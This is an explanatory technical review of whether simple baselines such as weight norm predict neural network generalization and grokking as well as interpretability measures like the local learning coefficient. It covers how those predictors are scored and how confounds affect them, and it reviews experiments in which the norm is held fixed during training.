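# Weight norm and other simple baselines compared with interpretability measures as predictors of generalization

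## Predictors, baselines and how their accuracy is scored

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are on a set of examples. The network generalizes if it also answers well on examples outside that set. Researchers have proposed dozens of predictors of generalization, computed from the weights or from the signals that pass between layers. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared more than 40 of them on over 10,000 image classifiers. Some proposed predictors rest on an elaborate theory of what the network has learned, but in several cases a number that takes far less computation, such as the overall size of the weights, has predicted generalization just as well.

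Nobody can test a trained network on every input it will meet, so it would be useful to have a number, computed from its internals, that indicates how well it will perform. A test set covers only the inputs that somebody thought to collect. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, add that test questions leak into training data from the web, and that two networks with identical test answers can rely on different computations, one of them a shortcut that fails in new conditions. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, would like networks to come with something like the tolerances of an engineering instrument, which specify where it may fail.

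### What the predictions are about

Much of this research concerns the generalization gap, the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on new data from the same source. A classifier that misclassifies 1% of its training images and 9% of new ones has a gap of 8 percentage points.

In research on the timing of abilities, the prediction target is instead the step at which an ability will appear, or the number of steps left until then, in a network that is still training.

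Other researchers want to predict what a finished network will do with particular inputs, often ones unlike its training data. In-distribution (ID) data resemble the training data, while out-of-distribution (OOD) data differ from them systematically. Li and colleagues built an example from strings of brackets. The ID strings were either properly nested, like (()), or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could classify them perfectly by either counting brackets or checking the nesting. OOD strings such as ))(( have equal numbers in the wrong order, so the two rules give different answers. All 270 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) reached at least 99% accuracy on ID strings. However, 66 of them accepted every OOD string, as the counting rule implies, while 28 rejected at least 90% of the OOD strings. The generalization gap was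 close to zero throughout, so even predicting it perfectly would not have shown which rule a network followed.

### Weight norm, weight decay and grokking

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights:

‖W‖ = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

The same calculation on a single weight matrix gives its Frobenius norm, and the norms of the layers combine by the same rule. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) square the Frobenius norms of a network's three weight matrices, add them and take the square root. The total doesn't show where in the network the large weights are. Two layers with Frobenius norms 3 and 4 give √(9 + 16) = 5, and so do two layers with norms 5 and 0, although the layer with norm 0 would pass on no signal.

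Papers compute "weight norm" in different ways. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) averages the logarithms of the layer norms, which gives about 1.24 for the layers with norms 3 and 4, and minus infinity for the layers with norms 5 and 0. Unless another norm is named, "weight norm" below means the square root of the summed squares.

Weight decay is a training setting that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In AdamW, a common training algorithm, the fraction is the learning rate (the size of the training steps) times a decay coefficient λ. With a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 1, each step removes 0.1% of every weight, so decay alone would reduce a weight to about 37% of its value in 1,000 steps. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes the setting as standard in language-model training. According to *Scale Weight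 Decay and Train Better* (2026), modern training sets are so large relative to the number of weights that overfitting is unlikely, and weight decay now mainly makes training steadier and lowers the final loss. The same paper explains why, under ordinary weight decay, the norm shrinks steadily once the learning rate has finished its initial rise. The norm in such a run therefore partly reflects how long the model has been training.

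Most experiments that compare weight norm with other measures concern grokking, a sharp rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported it in small transformers that learned tables of arithmetic. In the best-known run, the task was division modulo 97 (arithmetic that wraps round at 97, as a clock does at 12), with half of all the equations as training data. Accuracy on those equations was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half barely changed until 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up. That run used no weight decay, in order to emphasize how late generalization can begin. In a separate comparison on another task, networks trained with weight decay needed less than half the training data they needed with most of the other changes tested.

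*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) reduces grokking to a model with two weights. The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on one example, 1 + 1 = 2, which any two weights that sum to 2 fit. Training soon brings the weights near (0, 2), where the loss is almost zero but the model can't add correctly. With weights of (0, 2), it returns 10 for 3 + 5. Weight decay then moves the weights along the line of perfect fits to (1, 1), where the model adds correctly and the norm is smallest, at 1.41 compared with 2 at (0, 2). A smaller weight decay coefficient, λ, gives a lower loss but makes this move take longer.

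In this model the norm predicts generalization very well, but only because the correct solution has the smallest norm. The single training example fits the rule "double the second number" equally well. If that had been the rule to learn, the model would have started with the correct solution and weight decay would have moved it away.

Researchers disagree about whether a falling norm drives grokking in real networks. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reviews two influential accounts that give the norm a central role, along with later counterexamples. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports another counterexample, in which networks grokked modular addition and subtraction without weight decay while their norm rose continuously.

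### Kinds of internal measure

A scale measure grows when the weights or activations (the signals between layers) are multiplied by a constant greater than 1. The standard example is the weight norm, which doubles when every weight doubles.

A shape measure describes how singular values or eigenvalues are distributed, independent of their overall size. Martin and Mahoney use one called alpha. They take a layer's weight matrix W with N rows, form WᵀW/N, and compute its eigenvalues, which indicate how strongly the layer stretches its input along each of its main directions. The upper tail of the eigenvalue histogram usually falls off roughly as λ^(−α), where λ here is an eigenvalue and alpha is the fitted exponent. A low alpha means that a few directions are far stronger than the rest. Doubling every weight multiplies each eigenvalue by four but does not change alpha. In *Late-Stage Generalization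 Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) interpret an alpha near 2 as a sign of a well-trained layer, values above 5 or 6 as a sign of nearly random weights, and values below 2 as a sign of overfitting. They also warn that the fit is very sensitive to where one decides the tail begins, a choice that a sum of squares does not require.

Representational measures come from activations. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, a paper with the same lead author as the norm study, feed 512 fixed inputs to a network, record the activations just before the output, and compute the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. Dividing each eigenvalue by the total gives shares p₁, …, p_d, and the normalized spectral entropy is

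H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_d log p_d) / log d

Spectral entropy equals 1 when the activations vary equally in all d directions and 0 when they vary in only one. With two directions that hold 90% and 10% of the variance, it is 0.47. It is a shape measure because it uses shares of the variance, which don't depend on the activations' overall size. It is also a representational measure because it is computed from activations, so the two categories overlap.

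A mechanistic measure depends on knowing what algorithm the network uses. Earlier work had found that transformers trained on modular addition represent numbers as waves and combine them with trigonometric identities. The entropy paper therefore includes a Fourier alignment score, which would be meaningless for a network that translates French. For each of the ten directions in which the activations vary most, the team finds the sine or cosine wave, out of 96 candidates, that correlates best with it, and averages the ten correlations. Over five runs, the score rose from 0.115 in untrained networks to about 0.62 at the moment of grokking.

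Barez and colleagues reserve "mechanistic" for analyses that intervene on a network's internals and establish cause and effect. By that standard, the Fourier score is only a correlate. Below, "mechanistic measure" means a measure that assumes a particular algorithm, whether or not that algorithm has been shown to produce the behavior.

### Trivial baselines

A trivial baseline is a predictor that needs no account of what the network computes. Such baselines often match or beat more sophisticated methods. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write simple predictors for 36 scientific tasks on which journals in the Nature, Science and Cell families had published deep learning results. The typical simple predictor matched or beat the published system on 12 of the tasks.

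For predictions about a neural network, the usual baselines are these, in rough order of cost:

1. A constant guess, such as the average of all past cases or the most common outcome. Ellington and colleagues use the term "trivial predictor" for this, or for a fixed rule with nothing fitted to data.
2. The training settings: depth, width, learning rate, weight decay and so on. The developer chose them, so they are available before training starts.
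3. The training step.
4. The weight norm, which takes one pass over the weights and no data.
5. The training loss, or the average log-probability that the network assigns to the correct answers on its training examples. This requires running the network, though training software usually logs the loss anyway.
6. Accuracy on familiar data, which requires fresh labelled examples.

An internal measure can take much more computation than a simple baseline and predict no better. The local learning coefficient (LLC), from singular learning theory, measures how fast the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the permitted loss falls. In a small network that grokked modular addition, it followed nearly the same curve as the weight norm. A measure's raw score therefore matters less than its added predictive value, which is how much prediction improves when the measure is added to a model that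 already contains the baselines.

### Scoring a predictor

Three statistics recur. R² applies when the predictor outputs an amount, such as a number of steps:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

R² compares a predictor with a constant baseline, which is guessing the mean every time. A perfect predictor has an R² of 1, guessing the mean gives 0, and a negative value means the predictor did worse than that guess. In the entropy paper, Truong and colleagues fitted a power-law curve to each of several predictors of the steps remaining before grokking. The R² was 0.074 for the weight norm and −0.164 for the speed at which the norm was changing.

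R² depends on the fitted curve as well as the measure. In the same comparison, the correlation between the norm and the remaining steps is 0.433. If that is the ordinary linear correlation, a straight line fitted to the same points would have an R² of about 0.19, more than twice that of the power law. A low R² can therefore mean that the measure is uninformative or that the curve is the wrong shape.

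Rank correlation uses only the order of the cases, so it avoids the choice of curve. Kendall's version, τ, compares every pair of networks. A pair agrees if the network with the higher measure also has the larger generalization gap, and disagrees if it has the smaller one. τ is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. Suppose three networks have norms 10, 20 and 30 and gaps of 2, 5 and 4 points. Two pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ = 1/3. τ ranges from −1 when the order is reversed to 1 when it matches perfectly. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) points out that τ is directly useful for model selection, because it indicates how reliably the measure picks the better of two networks. It does not indicate how much better that network is, and *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural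 Networks* (2021) accordingly reports both Kendall's τ and a version of R².

Yes-or-no outcomes are usually scored with AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5. In the bracket experiment, an AUROC of 0.95 means that the predictor gives a network that follows the nesting rule a higher score than one that doesn't in 95 of 100 random pairs. AUROC also depends only on order, so a predictor can score well without a good threshold for classifying cases as positive.

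### One training run or many networks

All three statistics are calculated across a set of cases. Some researchers use checkpoints, which are copies of one network saved at successive points in its training. Others train many networks separately and compare them after training.

How well a baseline predicts depends on which networks are compared. Within a single run, the training step orders the checkpoints perfectly, while the training settings usually stay fixed and so predict nothing. Among networks trained for the same number of steps, the training settings can help with prediction but the step count can't. A study's design can also make a baseline less useful. Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network when its training loss reached a set threshold, so the training loss barely differed between networks.

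Within a run, any two quantities that drift steadily will correlate. Checkpoints from the same run are also far from independent. The comparison in the entropy paper uses 1,436 checkpoints from ten runs, so the real sample size is nearer to ten. The team's better test was to fit the entropy curve on nine runs and predict the tenth. Aוmeasure that works for part of a run can still fail later. Prakash and Martin trained networks far past grokking, until their test accuracy collapsed again. The norm had tracked the earlier phases but did not track the collapse.

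Comparisons between separately trained networks have a different weakness because the settings can affect both the measure and the outcome. Jiang and colleagues considered a hypothetical measure that captures a network's depth and is otherwise random. Over all their networks, it would reach a τ of 0.362, so it would order about 68% of pairs correctly. They then computed τ within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results over their seven settings. The score fell to 0.11 because the measure is informative only where depth varies.

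Pooling groups of models can reverse a trend that holds within each group, which is called Simpson's paradox. In one set of image classifiers that Martin and Mahoney studied, alpha fell as accuracy rose within every group of models of the same depth, as their theory predicts, but alpha rose with accuracy when all the depths were pooled.

A predictor's measured accuracy depends on how the test cases are chosen. Li and colleagues used only a network's depth, width and weight decay to predict which bracket rule it would follow. The AUROC was 0.95 when they split the networks at random, so that every combination of settings was likely to appear in both the fitting and test data. It fell to 0.54 when they tested on combinations that were absent from the fitting data.

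## The local learning coefficient and the weight norm

The local learning coefficient (LLC) belongs to singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many different weight settings compute the same function. In *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) studied the LLC in small networks that learn arithmetic. They were hopeful that similar methods could distinguish different kinds of generalization in industry-scale networks.

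Stan van Wingerden, who co-wrote the DevInterp software for estimating the LLC, built on that project. Van Wingerden trained a small grokking network, estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout the run, and plotted it beside the test loss. The two curves moved closely together, even though the LLC estimates used only training data.

A commenter then asked how well "unprincipled metrics" would do in the same setup, and suggested the L2 norm of the weights and the average log-probability of the training answers. Another participant repeated the experiment a few times with nearly the same settings and got much the same curves each time. This participant wasn't surprised, because the training of such a toy model contains so little information that many metrics might capture it. Van Wingerden got a very similar plot and concluded that the norm and the LLC "measure basically the same thing in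 this setup", but added that they don't always. This part of the exchange took place in February 2024 or later, since van Wingerden pointed to figures in a paper from that month.

The participants compared curves by eye over a handful of runs, and nobody reported a correlation or tested a forecast on a new run. The result is still disappointing given that the LLC takes far more computation than the norm and has a much more elaborate theory behind it.

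### What the LLC measures

Suppose that training has brought a network to weights w* at a local minimum of the loss. Pick a small tolerance ε and consider all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. They fill some volume V(ε), which shrinks as ε falls. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC as the exponent λ in

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

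where c is a constant. (This λ has nothing to do with the decay coefficient or the eigenvalues of the previous section. The full formula can also contain a power of −log ε, which leaves λ unchanged.)

With a single weight, the volume is just the width of an interval. A loss of w² stays below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. That interval has width 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. For a loss of w⁴ the width is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The minimum can also sit somewhere other than zero:

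| Loss | Norm at the minimum | Width at ε = 1 | Width at ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0 | 2 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 1/4 |
| (w − 10)² | 10 | 2 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| (w − 10)⁴ | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 1/4 |

Moving the minimum to w = 10 shifts the interval without changing its width, so the norm rises from 0 to 10 and the LLC, λ, stays the same. The definition of the LLC does not involve the norm. At its minimum, a network with loss (w − 10)⁴ has a larger norm and a lower LLC than one with loss w².

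The LLC also differs from ordinary curvature. At every tolerance, a loss of 100w² gives an interval one-tenth as wide as a loss of w² does. This changes c but not the exponent, which is the LLC. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) therefore advises against picturing a low LLC as a broad valley.

When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight, the LLC is the sum of their contributions. Each quadratic direction adds 1/2, each quartic direction adds 1/4, and a direction along which the loss does not change adds nothing. A model with d weights and no redundancy therefore has an LLC of d/2. Twice the LLC (2λ) is roughly the number of effective weights, so researchers also treat the LLC as a measure of complexity.

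### Why theory connects it to generalization

The theory concerns a Bayesian learner, which never settles on one weight setting. It starts with a prior φ(w) over all settings and then favors each one according to how well it fits n training examples. The share that goes to a region of weights is proportional to

Z = ∫ exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw

where L_n is the average loss on the training examples and the integral covers the region. The free energy is F = −log Z, so a region with low free energy gets a large share. Watanabe showed that for large n

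F ≈ n L_n(w*) + λ log n + smaller terms

If two regions fit the training data equally well, the difference between them comes mainly from λ log n. With 1,000 examples and LLCs that differ by 2, the learner gives the lower-LLC region 1,000², or a million, times more weight, ignoring smaller terms. With enough data, a better fit can outweigh a higher LLC. If one region has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 5, and another has a loss of 0.05 and an LLC of 10, the learner gives more weight to the first region until there are about 650 examples, and to the second after that.

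The formula for generalization error follows from the same expansion. On average, the learner's loss on the next example equals the increase in free energy from adding that example. Going from n to n + 1 examples increases the free energy by the best loss available in the region plus λ(log(n + 1) − log n), and the difference of logarithms is about 1/n. The expected loss on new data is therefore about λ/n above the best available loss. With λ = 50 and n = 1,000, the excess is about 0.05.

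The number of training examples stays fixed during a grokking run, so if the formula applied, a fall in λ would mean a proportional fall in the excess test loss. Van Wingerden gave three reasons it might not apply: gradient descent is not Bayesian updating, taking more training steps is not the same as seeing more examples, and the Bayesian generalization error is not exactly the test loss. The close match was therefore partly a surprise.

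With a Gaussian prior centered on zero, this expansion also includes the weight norm among its smaller terms, as ‖w*‖²/(2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the prior. One reply to van Wingerden pointed out that this term does not grow with n, unlike the LLC term, and that there is no known general reason for the weight norm and the LLC to be related. But the LLC term grows only as log n, which is 6.9 for a thousand examples and 13.8 for a million, so in a small experiment a large difference in squared norm could easily outweigh a difference in LLC.

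### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a network with thousands of weights. Lau and colleagues instead perturb the trained weights and record how much the loss rises. Their estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average of L_n over the sampled weights − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n

The sampler starts at w*. At each step it moves the weights slightly downhill on the loss for a small batch of data, pulls them back toward w* with strength γ, and adds random noise. If many directions leave the loss unchanged, the sampler can move far from w* without raising the loss, and the estimate is low.

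The formula gives the right answers in the one-weight examples. Without the pull, the sampler would visit each w with probability proportional to exp(−nβw²). Under that distribution nβw² averages exactly 1/2, and the same calculation for w⁴ gives 1/4. The pull depends on the distance from w*, not from zero, so the norm of the trained network doesn't enter the estimate directly.

Each checkpoint needs its own round of sampling. For a language model with about 3 million weights, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at every checkpoint, which took around 200 hours on an A100 GPU for one training run. For further runs, they used fewer chains and Google's TPU chips, which cut the time per run to about two hours. A model with only 50,000 weights took up to 72 CPU-hours per run, with 10 chains of 5,000 steps.

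The sampler also needs tuning. If its downhill steps are too large, the estimate diverges. If they are too small, the estimate hasn't converged when the chain ends. If the pull toward w* is too weak, the sampler moves away to a better minimum. Settings that work at the end of training can fail at earlier checkpoints. The weight norm has no such settings, so researchers can't adjust them, even unintentionally, until the curve looks right.

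The theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates when the pull toward the checkpoint's weights was strong enough, but they consider the reason an open question.

Lau and colleagues found that the estimator does well on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps between their layers and whose true LLC is known. They tested networks with up to 100 million weights. They also trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (a setting that carries over part of each step into the next) all gave a lower LLC and higher test accuracy, even though most of the runs ended with a training loss near zero. They plotted the LLC, test accuracy and training loss for these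 runs, but not the weight norm, which takes less compute and might have ordered the runs just as well.

### A transformer in which the LLC falls and the norm rises

The paper to which van Wingerden pointed contains a clear case where the two measures disagree. Hoogland and colleagues trained a 50,000-weight transformer on in-context linear regression. Each input sequence contains several pairs (x, y) that follow a hidden linear rule, plus some noise, and the network has to predict y for the next x. The rule changes from one sequence to the next, so the network must work it out from the examples in front of it. The team divided training into five stages at the points where the LLC curve levelled off:

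| Stage | Training steps | Change in test loss | Change in LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 |
| LR2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 |
| LR3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 |
| LR4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 |
| LR5 | 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 |

In LR3 and LR4, the LLC fell while the weight norm rose, so the network was moving toward a simpler solution with larger weights. A researcher who used the norm as a substitute that takes less compute would have been wrong about the direction of the LLC for more than half of the run.

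The table is equally strong evidence against the idea that the LLC follows test loss in general. Most of the improvement in test loss came in LR2, when the LLC rose by 149. In the team's 3-million-weight language model, test loss likewise fell in all five stages, while the LLC rose in four of them. This is consistent with the theory, because λ/n is the excess over the best loss available in a region, and in LR2 the network was moving to regions where that best loss was much lower. We can expect the LLC to follow test loss only when the training loss barely changes. Grokking meets that condition unusually well, since the network fits its training data long before it generalizes.

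A low LLC did not mean better generalization on unfamiliar inputs either. In LR3 and LR4, the network kept improving on typical sequences but became worse on sequences with unusually large values of x. At the same time, many of the weights in its normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, shrank to zero. The output then no longer depended on many other weights, and the team suspects this explains part of the drop in the LLC. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), the first version of the paper, stresses that this collapse happened without weight decay or any other explicit regularization (training settings that favor simpler solutions).

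Hoogland and colleagues also compared the LLC with the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss. Both statistics sometimes moved with the LLC and sometimes against it. Around step 20,000, for example, the curvature began to fall while the LLC was still rising. In the first version of the paper, they counted two of the four stage boundaries as visible in the Hessian statistics, but in the later version they counted only one, although both versions describe the same turning points in the curves.

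That comparison favors the LLC because the team used the LLC to locate the boundaries, so the Hessian could at best reproduce them. The boundaries' positions also depend on how much one smooths the LLC curve and how flat it must be to count as a plateau. The changes in behavior and internal structure that accompany most of the stages are better evidence for them. In this transformer, however, the first two boundaries are clearly visible in the test loss alone. The team plotted the norm and its slope beside the LLC but did not try to predict anything from either one.

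### Later studies of the LLC in grokking

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the number of steps between memorization and generalization in grokking depends exponentially on the change in free energy, much as the speed of a chemical reaction depends exponentially on an energy. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, of which 168 grokked, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the delay against the free-energy change. The slope was consistent with the hypothesis, but the R² was low. The study did not test the weight norm on the same 168 runs, so it is unclear whether any other measure would have predicted the delay better.

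Even a high R² would not have meant that the free-energy change could forecast the grokking delay. Calculating the free-energy change requires the LLC both before grokking and after it, when the delay is already known. A second test, on 60 tiny networks that go through several sudden changes during training, was inconclusive because the sign of the slope depended on the method Lakkapragada used to detect those sudden changes.

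Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) provide the most extensive evidence in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 53 with 100 random seeds. On average, the LLC rose to a peak and then declined as validation accuracy climbed, and it closely tracked the validation loss throughout. As in van Wingerden's experiment, they estimated the LLC from training data alone. They got similar results when they varied the modulus, network width, learning rate and weight decay.

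In the main text, Cullen and colleagues compare the LLC with an estimate of the Hessian trace, but not with the weight norm, which is the more obvious baseline. The LLC and the trace moved together until the end of grokking. After accuracy had levelled off, the LLC kept falling while the trace began to rise. The team explains this by suggesting that weight decay continued to simplify the network while making the loss steeper in the directions that still mattered. Because they think weight decay contributed to the LLC's decline, a comparison with the weight norm would have been especially useful.

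They explain grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a high LLC to a generalizing solution with a lower one. They note that singular learning theory ranks the two solutions for a Bayesian learner but doesn't determine when gradient descent will move from one to the other. Grokking also differs from the standard Bayesian transition, which happens as the number of examples grows and typically leads to a higher LLC, as in the 650-example case above.

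The team also derived formulas for the LLC of each solution, but the evidence for a falling LLC comes from the measured curves. For modulus p and K hidden units, the generalizing solution should have an LLC of about K(3p − 1)/2. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, as in the main experiment, that is 80,896. The formula for the memorizing solution gives at most pK/2, or 27,136, whereas a falling LLC would require it to be higher than the generalizing solution's. The figures aren't really comparable, because the memorizing formula treats the first layer as frozen and counts only the output weights.

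Comparing LLCs between different networks is even harder. Cullen and colleagues found that the final LLC grew in proportion to the network's width, although networks of every width generalized. Lakkapragada mentions an unpublished test on a wave-fitting task in which a large network that memorized had a lower LLC than a compact one that generalized. The LLC may therefore be a poor guide to which of two trained networks generalizes better, even if it tracks progress well within one grokking run.

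### Coincidence or regularization

One participant in the original exchange guessed that the simpler solution in this grokking task just happens to have the smaller norm. If so, the LLC and the norm respond to different properties, and a network that learns modular addition with weight decay changes both at once. The regression transformer fits this explanation well, since its LLC and norm moved in opposite directions for 280,000 steps.

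Another participant recalled that people who had thought about the problem for longer found a simple explanation based on regularization seemingly sufficient for the training dynamics, without singular learning theory. In this explanation, once the network fits its training data, weight decay is the main remaining influence on the weights and moves them toward a smaller solution that also generalizes. Truong and colleagues, for instance, apply weight decay to every weight matrix and treat the norm as the variable that controls when grokking happens. The LLC could then fall as a by-product, if the smaller solution also leaves more weights unused.

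These views are compatible, because weight decay could be the sole cause of grokking in modular addition even if low norm and low complexity go together there only by coincidence. But the regularization explanation applies only to runs in which something pushes the norm down, so it can't explain the networks in *When Data Falls Short*, which grokked without weight decay while their norm rose.

Runs of that kind would test the LLC much better than the original experiment did. If the LLC peaked and fell as usual while the norm climbed, it would be measuring something that the norm does not. The collapse in the regression transformer shows that training can lower the LLC without explicit regularization. If the LLC instead rose along with the norm, that would be strong evidence against the singular-learning account of grokking.

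## How the weight norm controls the timing of grokking

A weight norm that falls steadily during training would correlate with grokking even if it didn't affect it. According to two older explanations, the norm does affect grokking, and a 2026 experiment tested this by holding the norm fixed while a network trained.

### Two explanations based on weight decay

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, fixed a network's norm at one value, trained it to the lowest training loss it could reach there, and repeated this for many values. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is L-shaped. It is high when the weights are too small to fit the data and close to zero above a certain norm. The test loss is U-shaped, with its minimum near a critical norm w_c. A network that starts with a norm w₀ above w_c soon fits its training data. Weight decay then shrinks the norm exponentially until it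 reaches w_c, after about

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηλ) steps

where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a network that starts at twice the critical norm needs about 690 steps. With λ = 0.1 it needs about 6,900.

In a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, the time to generalize was inversely proportional to the weight decay λ over roughly two orders of magnitude. Liu and colleagues also produced grokking on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits where it doesn't normally occur, by using only 1,000 training images and unusually large initial weights. They almost eliminated grokking in modular addition by holding the weight norm at 0.8 times its usual initial value. Other results fit less well. A network predicting a molecular property showed delayed generalization with no weight decay, which they attribute to implicit regularization.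 On MNIST, networks with very little weight decay generalized sooner than the formula predicts.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a reason why the solution that generalizes has smaller weights. A classifier gives every possible answer a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Once all the training answers are right, larger logits still reduce the loss because they make the network more confident. But larger logits usually require larger weights, which weight decay opposes. Suppose the network contains two circuits, or internal mechanisms, that both give the right training answers, one by memorizing them and the other by computing the general rule. The circuit that produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm is more efficient, and training gradually strengthens it at the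 other's expense. In this account, the generalizing circuit is more efficient, but generalization comes late because the network learns the memorizing circuit faster.

The memorizing circuit has to store each new training example, so its efficiency falls as the dataset grows, while the general rule's efficiency stays the same. The general rule should therefore be more efficient above some critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked would lose its test accuracy if they continued training it on a dataset well below that size, and that a network trained near the critical size could end up with only partial test accuracy. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

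In Liu and colleagues' explanation, the norm has to fall before the network can generalize. In the circuit explanation, the norm falls because an efficient circuit is replacing an inefficient one, so the drop is partly a result of generalization. Neither explanation gave a way to forecast from early training when a network will grok. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) found that networks with less weight decay take much longer to grok, and it lists such a forecast as future work.

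### Similar norms at the moment of grokking

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, varied depth, architecture, weight decay and activation function (the nonlinear step between layers) in networks that learned addition modulo 97. Weight decay mattered most. In a four-layer network without attention, raising the weight decay λ from 0.0001 to 0.001 cut the average delay from 220,000 steps to about 25,000, close to the inverse relation in the earlier formula. The usable range was narrow. At λ = 0.00001 none of three runs grokked within 400,000 steps, and at λ = 0.002 none even fitted the training data.

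Their finding that four-layer networks consistently fail to grok probably also reflects the weight decay used. The networks that failed had a weight decay of λ = 0.002. Wider four-layer networks with a quarter of that weight decay and a higher learning rate grokked in all five runs.

Manir and Rupa then recorded the norm in six runs, dividing it by the square root of the number of weights. In the five runs with the same width, this normalized norm averaged 0.0219 at grokking, with a standard deviation of 0.0032. A network with the ReLU activation function grokked at almost the same norm as one with GELU (0.0219 and 0.0225) but took 6.9 times as long. Manir and Rupa concluded that the activation function affects how quickly the norm reaches a threshold but not the threshold itself. However, the GELU network had twice the weight decay, and the ReLU network took only 3.3 times as long as a GELU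 run with the same weight decay. The threshold also changed with weight decay, falling from 0.0254 to 0.0160 in the transformer when λ rose from 1 to 5.

Truong and colleagues found that the norm at grokking was much more consistent in a small network without attention. They counted a network as having grokked when its test accuracy reached 90%. On addition modulo 59, the norm at that point stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of examples used for training rose from 30% to 65%, a variation of 1–2%. With weight decay λ = 3, it stayed between 48.7 and 49.1 over a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time to grok changed sevenfold. The norm at grokking did depend on weight decay (63 at λ = 0.3 and 55 at λ = 1) and on the task (42 for modulus 29 and 67 for modulus 97).

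Grokking at a consistent weight norm is weaker evidence for a threshold than it seems. In Manir and Rupa's runs, grokking happened when the norm had nearly stopped falling, so any event in that period would have happened at about the same norm, whatever its cause. Finding out whether the norm matters requires experiments that change it.

### Holding the norm fixed

Truong and colleagues first trained networks normally to find the typical norm at grokking, ‖W‖c. They then repeated the training with the same initial weights and data. This time, from a chosen step before grokking onward, they multiplied all the weights by a single number after every step, so that the norm was always ρ times ‖W‖c. These are the median results of 16 runs at each setting, for modulus 59 and a learning rate of 0.001:

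| ρ | Norm held at | Steps to grok | Relative to ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 0.37 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1.0 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 3.3 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 6.8 |

Networks grokked at all four norms, so ‖W‖c is not a threshold that they have to reach. A higher norm delays grokking, and over much of the range the time T follows an exponential law:

T ∝ e^(αρ), with α ≈ 7.5

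This α is a growth rate and is unrelated to Martin and Mahoney's eigenvalue exponent. Raising ρ from 1.0 to 1.1 multiplies the time by e^0.75, or about 2.1, so 4,077 steps become roughly 8,600. One value of α fits four moduli between 41 and 71 if each norm is divided by its own task's ‖W‖c.

The paper's summary gives the effect of the norm on the grokking delay as about 19-fold, measured across the whole table, from ρ = 0.85 to 1.30. From 0.85 to 1.15, the measured ratio is 9.0, close to the 9.5 that α = 7.5 implies. Over the full range, the exponential law would give a ratio of 29, so the delay grows more slowly than exponentially at the highest norms. A finer sweep found that the exponential law holds up to about ρ = 1.25. Some runs at 1.30 had also not grokked by the 30,000-step limit, which makes that median slightly too low. In earlier experiments with a 20,000-step limit, the team saw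 no grokking at 1.30 and concluded that a high norm prevents it.

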